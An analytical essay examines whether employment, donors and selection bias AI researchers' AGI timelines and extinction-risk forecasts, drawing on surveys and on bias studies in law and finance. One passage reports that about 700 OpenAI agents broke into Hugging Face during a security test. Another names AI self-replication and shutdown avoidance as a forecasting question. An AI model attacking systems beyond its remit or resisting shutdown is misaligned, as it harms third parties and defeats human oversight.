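*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger survey, with 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, and found some differences by sector. This is the survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Researchers at firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which is not what we would expect if working for a company makes people exaggerate what AI can do. With about 50 categories of worry to compare,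 two or three differences would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, but the hype result (p = 0.00002) is far too strong for that.

The survey's question about training data is probably its best test of self-interest, because requiring permission would directly cost AI companies money. Among researchers in industry, 43% said that companies should need explicit permission from the creators of text and images, compared with 47% in academia, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If employment barely shifts opinion on a question where companies' financial interest is so clear, a large effect on estimates of extinction risk seems less likely. However, most of these industry researchers don't work for the companies that train the largest models, so their own pay may not depend on the answer.

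Respondents differed more clearly by their beliefs about AGI than by their employer. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name alignment or existential risk as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting AGI can therefore lead people to join either a company or a safety organisation.

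Most researchers doubt that current methods will be enough to produce AGI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, as O'Donovan and colleagues report. In the Cybernews poll, besides the 52% who thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods were sufficient and 26% said they might be, according to Playtech. The two polls don't show that opinion has shifted, because "scaling up" is narrower than "current methods" and Cybernews asked far fewer people. Researchers who doubt scaling may also still forecast AGI soon if they expect the missing breakthrough soon.

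### Company leaders' dates and LEAP's

Company leaders' forecasts differ from those of published researchers far more than industry researchers' forecasts differ from those of academics. In late 2025, company leaders' dates for human-level AI ranged from 2026 to 2029. Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new Astra model might mark the start of the AGI era. LEAP's median forecasts from spring 2026, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

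Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. If it does, the experts' median forecasts give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. So when a leader predicts AGI in 2029, the median LEAP expert gives it only about a 20% chance of arriving even by 2039.

Part of the gap comes from LEAP's demanding definition of AGI. A leader who talks about "human-level AI" usually makes a much weaker claim. But definitions are unlikely to explain the full two-decade gap, because Portfolio also notes that the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs do.

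Careers in AI don't seem to explain the dates LEAP's experts gave. Presumably few of the superforecasters have such careers, yet they expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

### Inside knowledge, fundraising or selection

Leaders see systems before anyone else does. A head start of a few months can't by itself explain a gap of 20 years, but it might if they see progress speeding up. If so, outsiders should move towards the leaders' dates as the systems become public. That has happened at least once. The survey date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Two widely publicised open letters about AI risk came out in the same period,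 so the systems may not explain the whole shift.

LEAP's panellists have changed their forecasts less. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts who answered both waves raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 an average of 0.20 points on a ten-point scale of technological importance. Superforecasters raised theirs an average of 0.39 points. Both groups' averages moved closer to the leaders' views, but most individuals hardly changed their answers.

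Leaders are also raising money, and an early date makes a better pitch. Brockman's hint fits both this explanation and the inside-knowledge one, because it came when OpenAI had a product to launch and he had new results in front of him. A better test would compare leaders' public dates with dates given anonymously by their own technical staff, who see the same systems but don't have to persuade investors. Not every founder argues for short timelines, either. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

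The evidence for selection is older and more direct. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted public predictions by the forecaster's field and recorded the first year in which each person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. For predictions since 2000, the median year was 2031 among futurists, 2033 among people working specifically on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, and 2101 among everyone else. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least 60 years among the least optimistic.

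This pattern had appeared by 2015, before OpenAI existed, so today's company shares can't have caused it. AI Impacts points out that selection can make a field look biased even if each member made an honest guess. Suppose researchers' dates form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13 years, and the earliest third go to work on AGI. Their median will be about 18 years earlier than everyone else's, the same gap AI Impacts found, even though neither new knowledge nor pay changed anyone's forecast. The real data don't prove that selection caused the gap, because the predictions come from different years and AGI researchers may also have known more.

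Shane Legg's career also fits the pattern. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, was publicly giving 2028 as his expected date for human-level AI by 2011, three years before Google bought the company, and he still gave even odds for 2028 in 2023. If he had been changing his forecast to suit each funding round, it would probably have moved in those 12 years. Selection probably explains a good part of the leaders' early dates, and inside knowledge some of the rest. The fundraising explanation is plausible but has the least direct evidence.

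### The record of past forecasts

Some company forecasts have already failed. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human probably within a year and at most within two. According to Playtech, only 5.9% of researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll thought that superintelligence (AI that considerably outperforms the best human experts across many fields) already existed. Musk's forecast is easy to check because he gave a clear milestone and a deadline, whereas forecasts of "a few years" from leaders who give no probability or definition are much harder to check.

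Sceptical experts have made clear mistakes in the other direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP's experts forecast the best score that any AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure years early, scoring 33% on one quarterly set of problems. The problems change over time and later scores could be lower, but the question will still resolve at 33% or higher. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and noted that its earlier work had found the same tendency.

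When Epoch AI scored predictions about AI progress in 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but not significantly. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what high scores lead to. Epoch AI itself notes that large gains on benchmarks may or may not lead to wider effects on society. The coding result is a reason to trust the experts' caution about near-term capabilities less, but it doesn't show that the leaders' AGI dates are right.

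### Grants, computing and control over publication

Companies can influence forecasts by people they don't employ. An academic who depends on a company's grant or free computing still counts as an academic in the comparisons above. If company money made both industry and academic respondents calmer about AI, their medians would still match, and the comparison would show no effect. Surveys could address this by asking respondents about their funding as well as their employer.

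Computing power gives companies a lot of leverage over what academics can study. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. A professor with good ideas but little hardware therefore has trouble checking a lab's claims about its largest models. Most respondents to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. One complained that only rich organisations can afford the necessary chips, which excludes everyone else from research and development.

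Companies also choose which of their results to publish, and seeing only some of them can bias even an honest forecaster's predictions. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Unnamed sources also described a reluctance to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had widened the team's scope. These complaints were about economic research rather than AGI dates, and outsiders can't see the unpublished work. But the complaint that OpenAI played down harms fits poorly with the popular theory that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products.

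### Whether danger warnings are marketing

According to that theory, a warning that AI could kill everyone also advertises how powerful it is. The theory is somewhat plausible, since a company can call its product dangerous and still charge for access to it. But it implies that people in industry would talk up the risk, and the surveys don't show that. Industry respondents gave the same median extinction risk as academics in 2023, and researchers at firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much. If the warnings are marketing, they are a strategy of leaders and a few prominent employees, not of most industry researchers.

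A warning is better evidence of sincere belief when an insincere person would be unlikely to give it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of leaders who fear AI would warn about it in public, and 40% of leaders who don't fear it would do the same for publicity. A warning would then multiply the odds that a leader is sincere by a factor of only 1.5. Suppose also that 2% of employees who fear AI would resign in protest, and 0.1% of those who don't would do so for attention. A resignation would then multiply the odds that an employee is sincere by a factor of 20.

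Some warnings from AI company employees involve personal sacrifice. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, where he had trained models for three years, to claim that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24.1 million views for his post, so he gained attention as well as losing a salary. Other departing staff have also taken financial risks. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement.

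Current and former insiders then backed Coxon's warning. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". SMARTmania describes interviews by Palisade Research in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda, who still works at DeepMind, said at least 10% and called that figure absurdly high. It's hard to see how DeepMind gains from Nanda saying this.

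These people may be sincere but wrong. Companies with thousands of employees will also have a few who are frightened enough to resign or speak out, even if the typical employee is relaxed.

Actions that seem to go against a company's own interests are harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test, and it invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI sells agents to businesses, so it is unlikely to have made the disclosure as advertising. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet.

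Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower development and independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Both companies would lose sales in a real slowdown, which counts against the marketing theory. But they would lose much less if the slowdown also bound their competitors, and it could even protect their lead. According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that companies overstate how far slowing down is purely a coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own. If one company stopped while its rivals continued, that would be much stronger evidence that its leaders believe their own warnings.

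## Philanthropic funders, safety organisations and think tanks

Many of the organisations that produce AGI forecasts have no AI product to sell, but they need donors, who often already worry about AI. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $345,000 to AI Impacts for its survey of AI researchers, following earlier support in June 2022. It has also employed Ajeya Cotra and funded Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. In 2023 it paid for a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and worried experts argue for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' report on the project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, thanks Holden Karnofsky, who had led the foundation's work on AI risk, for his comments.

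Other funders have backed surveys by think tanks. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed US national security practitioners in 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the non-profit as both a partner in the project and a supporter of it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank, surveyed experts with money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to its article *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026).

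| Forecasting work | Funder | Funder's other role |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Open Philanthropy ($345,000 grant) | None reported |
| Biological Anchors, 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Employed the author |
| Sceptics and worried experts, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Staff referred worried participants |
| National security practitioners, 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Partner in the project |
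| Council on Foreign Relations survey, 2026 | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | None reported |

How a funder could affect the result depends on whose opinion it is paying for. Cotra gave her own forecast, so her employer could have influenced what she believed. AI Impacts reports the views of thousands of other people, and its funders have no influence over most of them. Those funders could affect the result only through the questions, the invitation list and the choice of which figures to publish first.

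### The charge that safety money makes the survey alarming

In 2024 Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers suspected the effective altruism movement had influenced the questions about extinction in a survey by AI Impacts. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human survival. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of the movement.

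Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey and declined to answer it. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

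Dietterich's criticism doesn't apply to the question behind the 5% headline, which asks about "future AI advances" and lets anyone who thinks HLMI is impossible answer 0%. Van Erven is right that the question gives no mechanism, but the version that does give one (human inability to control AI) had a higher median, 10%, so vagueness probably didn't raise the figure. Mitchell's point is fair, since any list of venues leaves some people out. But people who publish on AI ethics also chose their field partly because of their views, so adding them would introduce a new selection effect.

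Dietterich's example matters more than his argument. He is a prominent sceptic who opened the survey and left because of its content, and AI Impacts' checks have the most trouble detecting that kind of non-response. Mitchell didn't respond either, but only because she ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

Katja Grace responded to the criticism about funders on the AI Impacts blog. She wrote that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone to get it. She added that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to raise the response rate and reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce some to thank the donor. She had also told Scientific American that she wrote one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues'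 beliefs vary more than people think.

Payments to respondents probably don't account for most of the grant. If all 2,778 respondents in 2023 had accepted their $50, the total would have been about $139,000, or 40% of the $345,000. Grace's round figure of $100,000 is 29%. The rest presumably paid for running the survey, which is a normal use of a grant but means the organisation also depended on the money.

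She answers the charge of deliberate distortion fairly convincingly. A team that wanted to frighten people wouldn't have asked half of its respondents about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before mentioning extinction, or published the results for every wording, as AI Impacts did.

But Grace doesn't answer the charge that funding shapes the agenda. Funding may be easy to find because foundations that fear extinction want someone to ask about it. They don't need to pressure a researcher who already thinks the question is important. Paying respondents affects who answers but not what the survey asks, so it doesn't address the charge either. AI Impacts also asks a single question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace admits that many respondents may have something other than literal extinction in mind, and that calling the result a "risk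 of extinction" can mislead. On this evidence, donors probably had much more influence over which question researchers answered than over how they answered it.

### Sceptics and worried experts, after months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues reported median extinction forecasts ranging from 0.38% among superforecasters to 4.75% among general experts on existential risk. Participants worked in teams and had incentives to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts, but neither group persuaded the other much.

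Safety funding is unlikely to explain the whole gap between experts and superforecasters, because the gap wasn't limited to AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the institute, notes that experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters on most questions, although the two groups disagreed most about AI. Selection and better information would each produce higher estimates across many subjects.

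The expert medians also depend on very few people. In the tournament, five AI specialists estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100, and their median was 25%. When the institute asked 23 of the tournament's AI specialists the same question in a later survey, the median was 5%. The median among superforecasters, who were more numerous, was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The survey had no incentives for accuracy, which could have affected the answers, but a drop of this size is about what one might see when most of the group answers instead of a handful.

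The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community referred the concerned group. Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

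| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" here included both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The gap between the concerned group's estimate and the sceptics' narrowed from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but argument was not the only cause. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they had done so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The concerned group's estimate was still more than 160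 times the sceptics'.

The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, which can easily explain why they started so far apart. The 25% figure therefore does not measure how worried AI experts are in general. The AI experts in the tournament had given 3%, though for extinction alone. Recruitment may also explain some of the groups' stubbornness, because people with settled views are more likely to be known to a funder as "concerned", or to a forecasting institute as sceptical.

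Recruitment explains the pattern of agreement less well. The concerned group was no more confident than the sceptics that very capable AI would arrive this century, though it should have been if it had just absorbed a community's enthusiasm for AI. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Each could also summarise the other's arguments accurately. Rosenberg and colleagues think the deeper difference is in worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

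New evidence may not settle the disagreement soon. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between a typical pair from opposite camps from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

Another informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though it could also be conformity. Either way, a funder could affect forecasts without paying for any particular answer, by helping to decide who works together and comes to trust each other.

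The study is also some evidence that Open Philanthropy's funding doesn't buy agreement with its views. The foundation paid for a report in which the sceptics, after working more than twice as many hours as the other group, put the probability of its biggest AI worry at about 1 in 800.

### The charge that the same foundation was too calm

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, makes the opposite complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the best-known people warning that AI will probably kill everyone. He argues that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy allocated its money on the mistaken beliefs that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and that the chance of ruin was under 10%. He cites reports by Cotra, whose median was about 2050, and Joe Carlsmith, who put the risk at about 5%. He says foundation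 staff told him in person that those reports were representative and that views like them would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

Yudkowsky asked for counterevidence but set a demanding standard. He wanted cases where people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates controlled substantial funding, or where the foundation put its reputation behind their views. Showing that staff could disagree in meetings wasn't enough. He blamed a mixture of selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", but didn't estimate how much each contributed.

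His description of the foundation's beliefs is partly right. A researcher who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre that the foundation funded, commented on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that "~30 years" and "~10%" were reasonable summaries for 2020. Karnofsky wrote that in 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031, and accepts that his old dates may count as bad forecasts.

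It's less clear that the old forecasts were wrong. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra was predicting AI that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year, which is much more than most definitions of AGI require. He still considers 2050 a reasonable forecast for AI with that effect.

Yudkowsky's claim that effective altruists in Oxford expected AGI to take 30 years or more looks wrong. In 2017, the philosopher Toby Ord asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their AGI forecasts. Their eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle forecast was 17 years away. They plotted their forecasts without seeing each other's, so simple conformity on the day is unlikely to explain the results.

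The more important dispute is about grants. Karnofsky says that from 2016 to 2022 he spent a lot of time on what the foundation should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away. Another commenter cited a 2016 document in which Karnofsky wrote that a chance above 10% of AGI before 2036 was important to how highly he prioritised AI. This makes sense for a funder, because the most likely date for AGI isn't always the one that matters most for a grant. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 10% chance of AGI within 20 years and that a grant would do ten times as much good in that case as it would otherwise. The expected benefit is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit from early AGI and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from all other cases. A foundation with these estimates should give slightly more weight to early AGI, even though it thinks AGI is probably further away.

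Yudkowsky doesn't accept this defence. He thinks that money given "just in case" tends to produce papers that do more harm than good, and that a respected foundation calmly mentioning a 10% chance made it harder for others to convey urgency. Both claims are hard to check because nobody knows what the field would have done without the foundation.

The most concrete evidence for his view concerns a grant to MIRI. One commenter says that, according to the foundation's own write-up, it considered amounts from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lowest because of the signal it would send. If so, MIRI received up to $1 million less because of how supporting it would look. But the decision may have had more to do with MIRI's poor reputation among academics than with its timelines.

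The CHAI researcher recalled asking someone at the foundation for an opinion and being frustrated when they refused because the foundation didn't want grantees to fit their beliefs to its own. He thinks many people deferred to the foundation anyway, mainly because they respected its thinking. Another commenter described a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the foundation who took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that saying so publicly would attract others to AI without persuading them that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, some public forecasts may have given later dates for AGI than private ones, for reasons that had little to do with money.

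Yudkowsky extended the charge to superforecasters, suggesting that a funder who hires them gets the low numbers it wants. A commenter replied that their numbers were far lower than the foundation's. Cotra's 2020 model had predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025, whereas superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. If they had been trying to match the funder, they would have predicted much faster progress. Yudkowsky partly conceded, but suggested that they might have sensed which kind of disagreement the foundation would welcome. He noted that all the prize money in a contest for essays to change the foundation's views went to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. A funder might also welcome forecasts more extreme than its own, because they would make it look moderate. The theory that funders get the forecasts they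 want can therefore explain forecasts on either side of the funder's view, so neither result supports it.

The same exchange shows how easily outsiders can miss a funding tie. A commenter had searched Open Philanthropy's grants for the name and university of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and then cited forecasts he had commissioned as probably independent of the foundation. Steinhardt replied that the foundation had paid for them by sending money directly to Hypermind, the company that supplied the forecasters.

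The two charges against Open Philanthropy can both be true if its money moves people towards its own position, which was more worried than most AI researchers and much less worried than Yudkowsky. Forecasts from its grantees should then cluster around 5–10%. The AI Impacts median fits this pattern, but the 0.12% and 20% in the 2023 study don't. However, these studies collected other people's forecasts, and Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with researchers who depend on the foundation to fund their own work. A much better test would compare the forecasts of successful applicants with those of applicants who narrowly missed out, before and after the funding decision.

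### Think-tank staff and surveys

No published study appears to show whether taking a safety funder's grant or joining a think tank changes a person's AGI forecast. Field's small survey compared safety researchers and academics at one point in time, so it couldn't separate the effect of the job from the reasons people took it.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. About a third of them (119) work on AI policy, at organisations as different as Brookings, RAND, Epoch AI and the AI Now Institute. The headline results combine all the experts, which could hide a considerable difference between the policy staff and the rest. If every panellist answered a question and all the policy staff gave higher answers than everyone else, the median of the other 220 would be at only about the 33rd percentile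 of the full panel. If the policy staff all gave lower answers, it would be at about the 68th.

A recent wave would especially suit this comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about the chance that a catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population, either from any cause or directly from AI. If safety-funded policy staff gave higher estimates for AI but not for other causes, the difference would be specific to AI rather than reflect a general tendency to expect disaster.

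The national security survey in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reached people whom forecasters usually struggle to recruit, including former under secretaries, retired generals and serving officials. Most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Over half put the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they considered acceptable.

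The second result need not be as alarming as it sounds, because someone who puts the risk at 1% and would accept 1% counts the same as someone who puts it at 50% and would accept 5%. According to the foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the sample size was meant to prevent bias in either direction. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if those who agree to take part are unusually worried.

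Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose LEAP experts gave a median AGI date of 2050 in an overlapping period, assuming AGI arrives this century. Because the institute helped produce both surveys, its own views are unlikely to explain why the results differ so much. The difference could come from the definition of AGI, the choice of respondents or the Future of Life Institute's involvement, but the surveys differ in too many ways to say which mattered most.

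Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* analyses 362 responses to the Council on Foreign Relations survey *AI and the Next Global Order*, collected from the council's members and partner institutes between April and June 2026. The questions cover who will control advanced AI by 2035 and how well countries will govern it. None covers when AGI will arrive or how likely extinction is, so the survey is less useful here than its size suggests.

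The survey included a question about where respondents work. Of the 232 who gave personal details, roughly 26 (11%) worked at think tanks and 23 (10%) at AI labs or infrastructure companies. Brandt and Segal don't compare the two groups' answers. With groups that small, a difference would have to be about 28 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Answers did differ by that much between age groups, with 61% of respondents aged 35–49 expecting a few actors to control the most advanced AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. Any comparison between lab and think-tank staff would therefore need to allow for age, because a difference between generations could be mistaken for an effect of employer.

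Think tanks can also overstate their results when they summarise them. In its list of takeaways, the council claims that more than 70% of respondents called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. Respondents had rated how various events would affect governance if they happened within three years, but they had not been asked which was the most likely trigger. More than 70% thought an accident would lead to more coherent rules, and more than 70% also thought a binding treaty would.

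## What other fields show about payment and expert judgement

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI experts to different funders and compared their forecasts, but researchers have run similar experiments with forensic experts, law students and business students. Random assignment to a side should give the two groups similar views at the start, so a selection effect is unlikely to explain any later difference in their answers.

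### The same offenders, for different clients

Psychologists and psychiatrists who testify in American courts are supposed to be objective whichever side hires them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether they are in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the team offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on assessing sexual offenders in exchange for some paid consulting afterwards, and 108 of them went on to review the same case files. The researchers deceived some into thinking they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence.

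Each expert scored four offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought they worked for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* calls the effect dramatic and says it was much larger on the more subjective instrument.

Everyone in the experiment got paid, so the difference came from whom they thought they were working for. Studies of real court cases had already found that experts lean towards the side that hired them. But *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that these studies can't explain why, because they aren't true experiments. A lawyer might hire an expert who already agrees with her.

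### Predicting a judge's award

Lawsuits allow a cleaner measurement because both sides can predict the same number. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. According to Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), both people read the same 27 pages of testimony and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

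Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the case. Others learned this only after reading it and making their predictions, so their side couldn't have affected what they predicted. Pairs who knew their sides from the start more often failed to settle. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

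Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that, across this series of experiments, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. For that paper, they ran the same lawsuit with 98 MBA students and asked a random half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting. Without the list, plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than defendants', a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. With the list, the gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The share of pairs who failed to settle was 35% without the list and 4% with it.

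Participants earned money or marks for an accurate prediction, so they had a reason to write down what they really thought, which makes the bias look sincere. In related work by the same researchers, telling people about the bias made no difference. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a similar effect with no client or fee involved. His 391 law students argued a mock Supreme Court insider trading case in class, then predicted in an anonymous survey who would win. Over half of those he assigned to the government's side predicted a government win, compared with under a fifth of those on the other side. Students who played judges were in between. In most classes, students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some students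 that he now wanted their opinion as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

Telling people at the outset to be fair doesn't seem to work either. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants were told to be objective while investigating a university cheating case for one side, but still favoured that side.

Spamann's result also separates the effect of taking a side from the effect of a financial reward. If arguing for a side is enough to change a prediction, then a salary could matter mainly because it comes with a team and a cause, and an unpaid volunteer at a campaign group could be as biased as a shareholder. He adds that a gap between the predictions of two randomly assigned groups proves that someone is wrong but doesn't show who. One side might be badly biased and the other not at all.

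### Analysts whose banks sold the shares

Payments are easier to see in finance. When a company first sells shares to the public, the bank that manages the sale (the underwriter) earns a large fee. The bank also employs analysts who advise investors on what to buy, and those who help attract underwriting business may receive bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who don't.

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 American share offerings from 1990 and 1991. They found 214 "buy" recommendations made within a year of the offerings, 112 from the underwriters' own analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. The table gives average returns relative to shares in companies of similar size.

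| Period | Underwriter recommended | Another firm recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | 4.1% |
| Three days around it | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Three months from it | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| One year from it | −5.3% | 13.1% |

Over a year, the picks of underwriters' analysts did 18.4 percentage points worse than other analysts' picks. Controlling for size, timing and industry reduced the gap to 15.5 points, which is borderline statistically significant. If the underwriters' analysts had used inside knowledge well, their picks should have done better than the others.

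The same banks did better when they recommended other banks' clients, so skill doesn't explain the pattern. This was true of 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. A panel could make the same comparison for AI by asking staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to forecast both companies' results on the same tests, then checking whether each group overrates its own employer. But people who admired a company before joining it would show the same pattern, so the panel would also need forecasts they made before joining.

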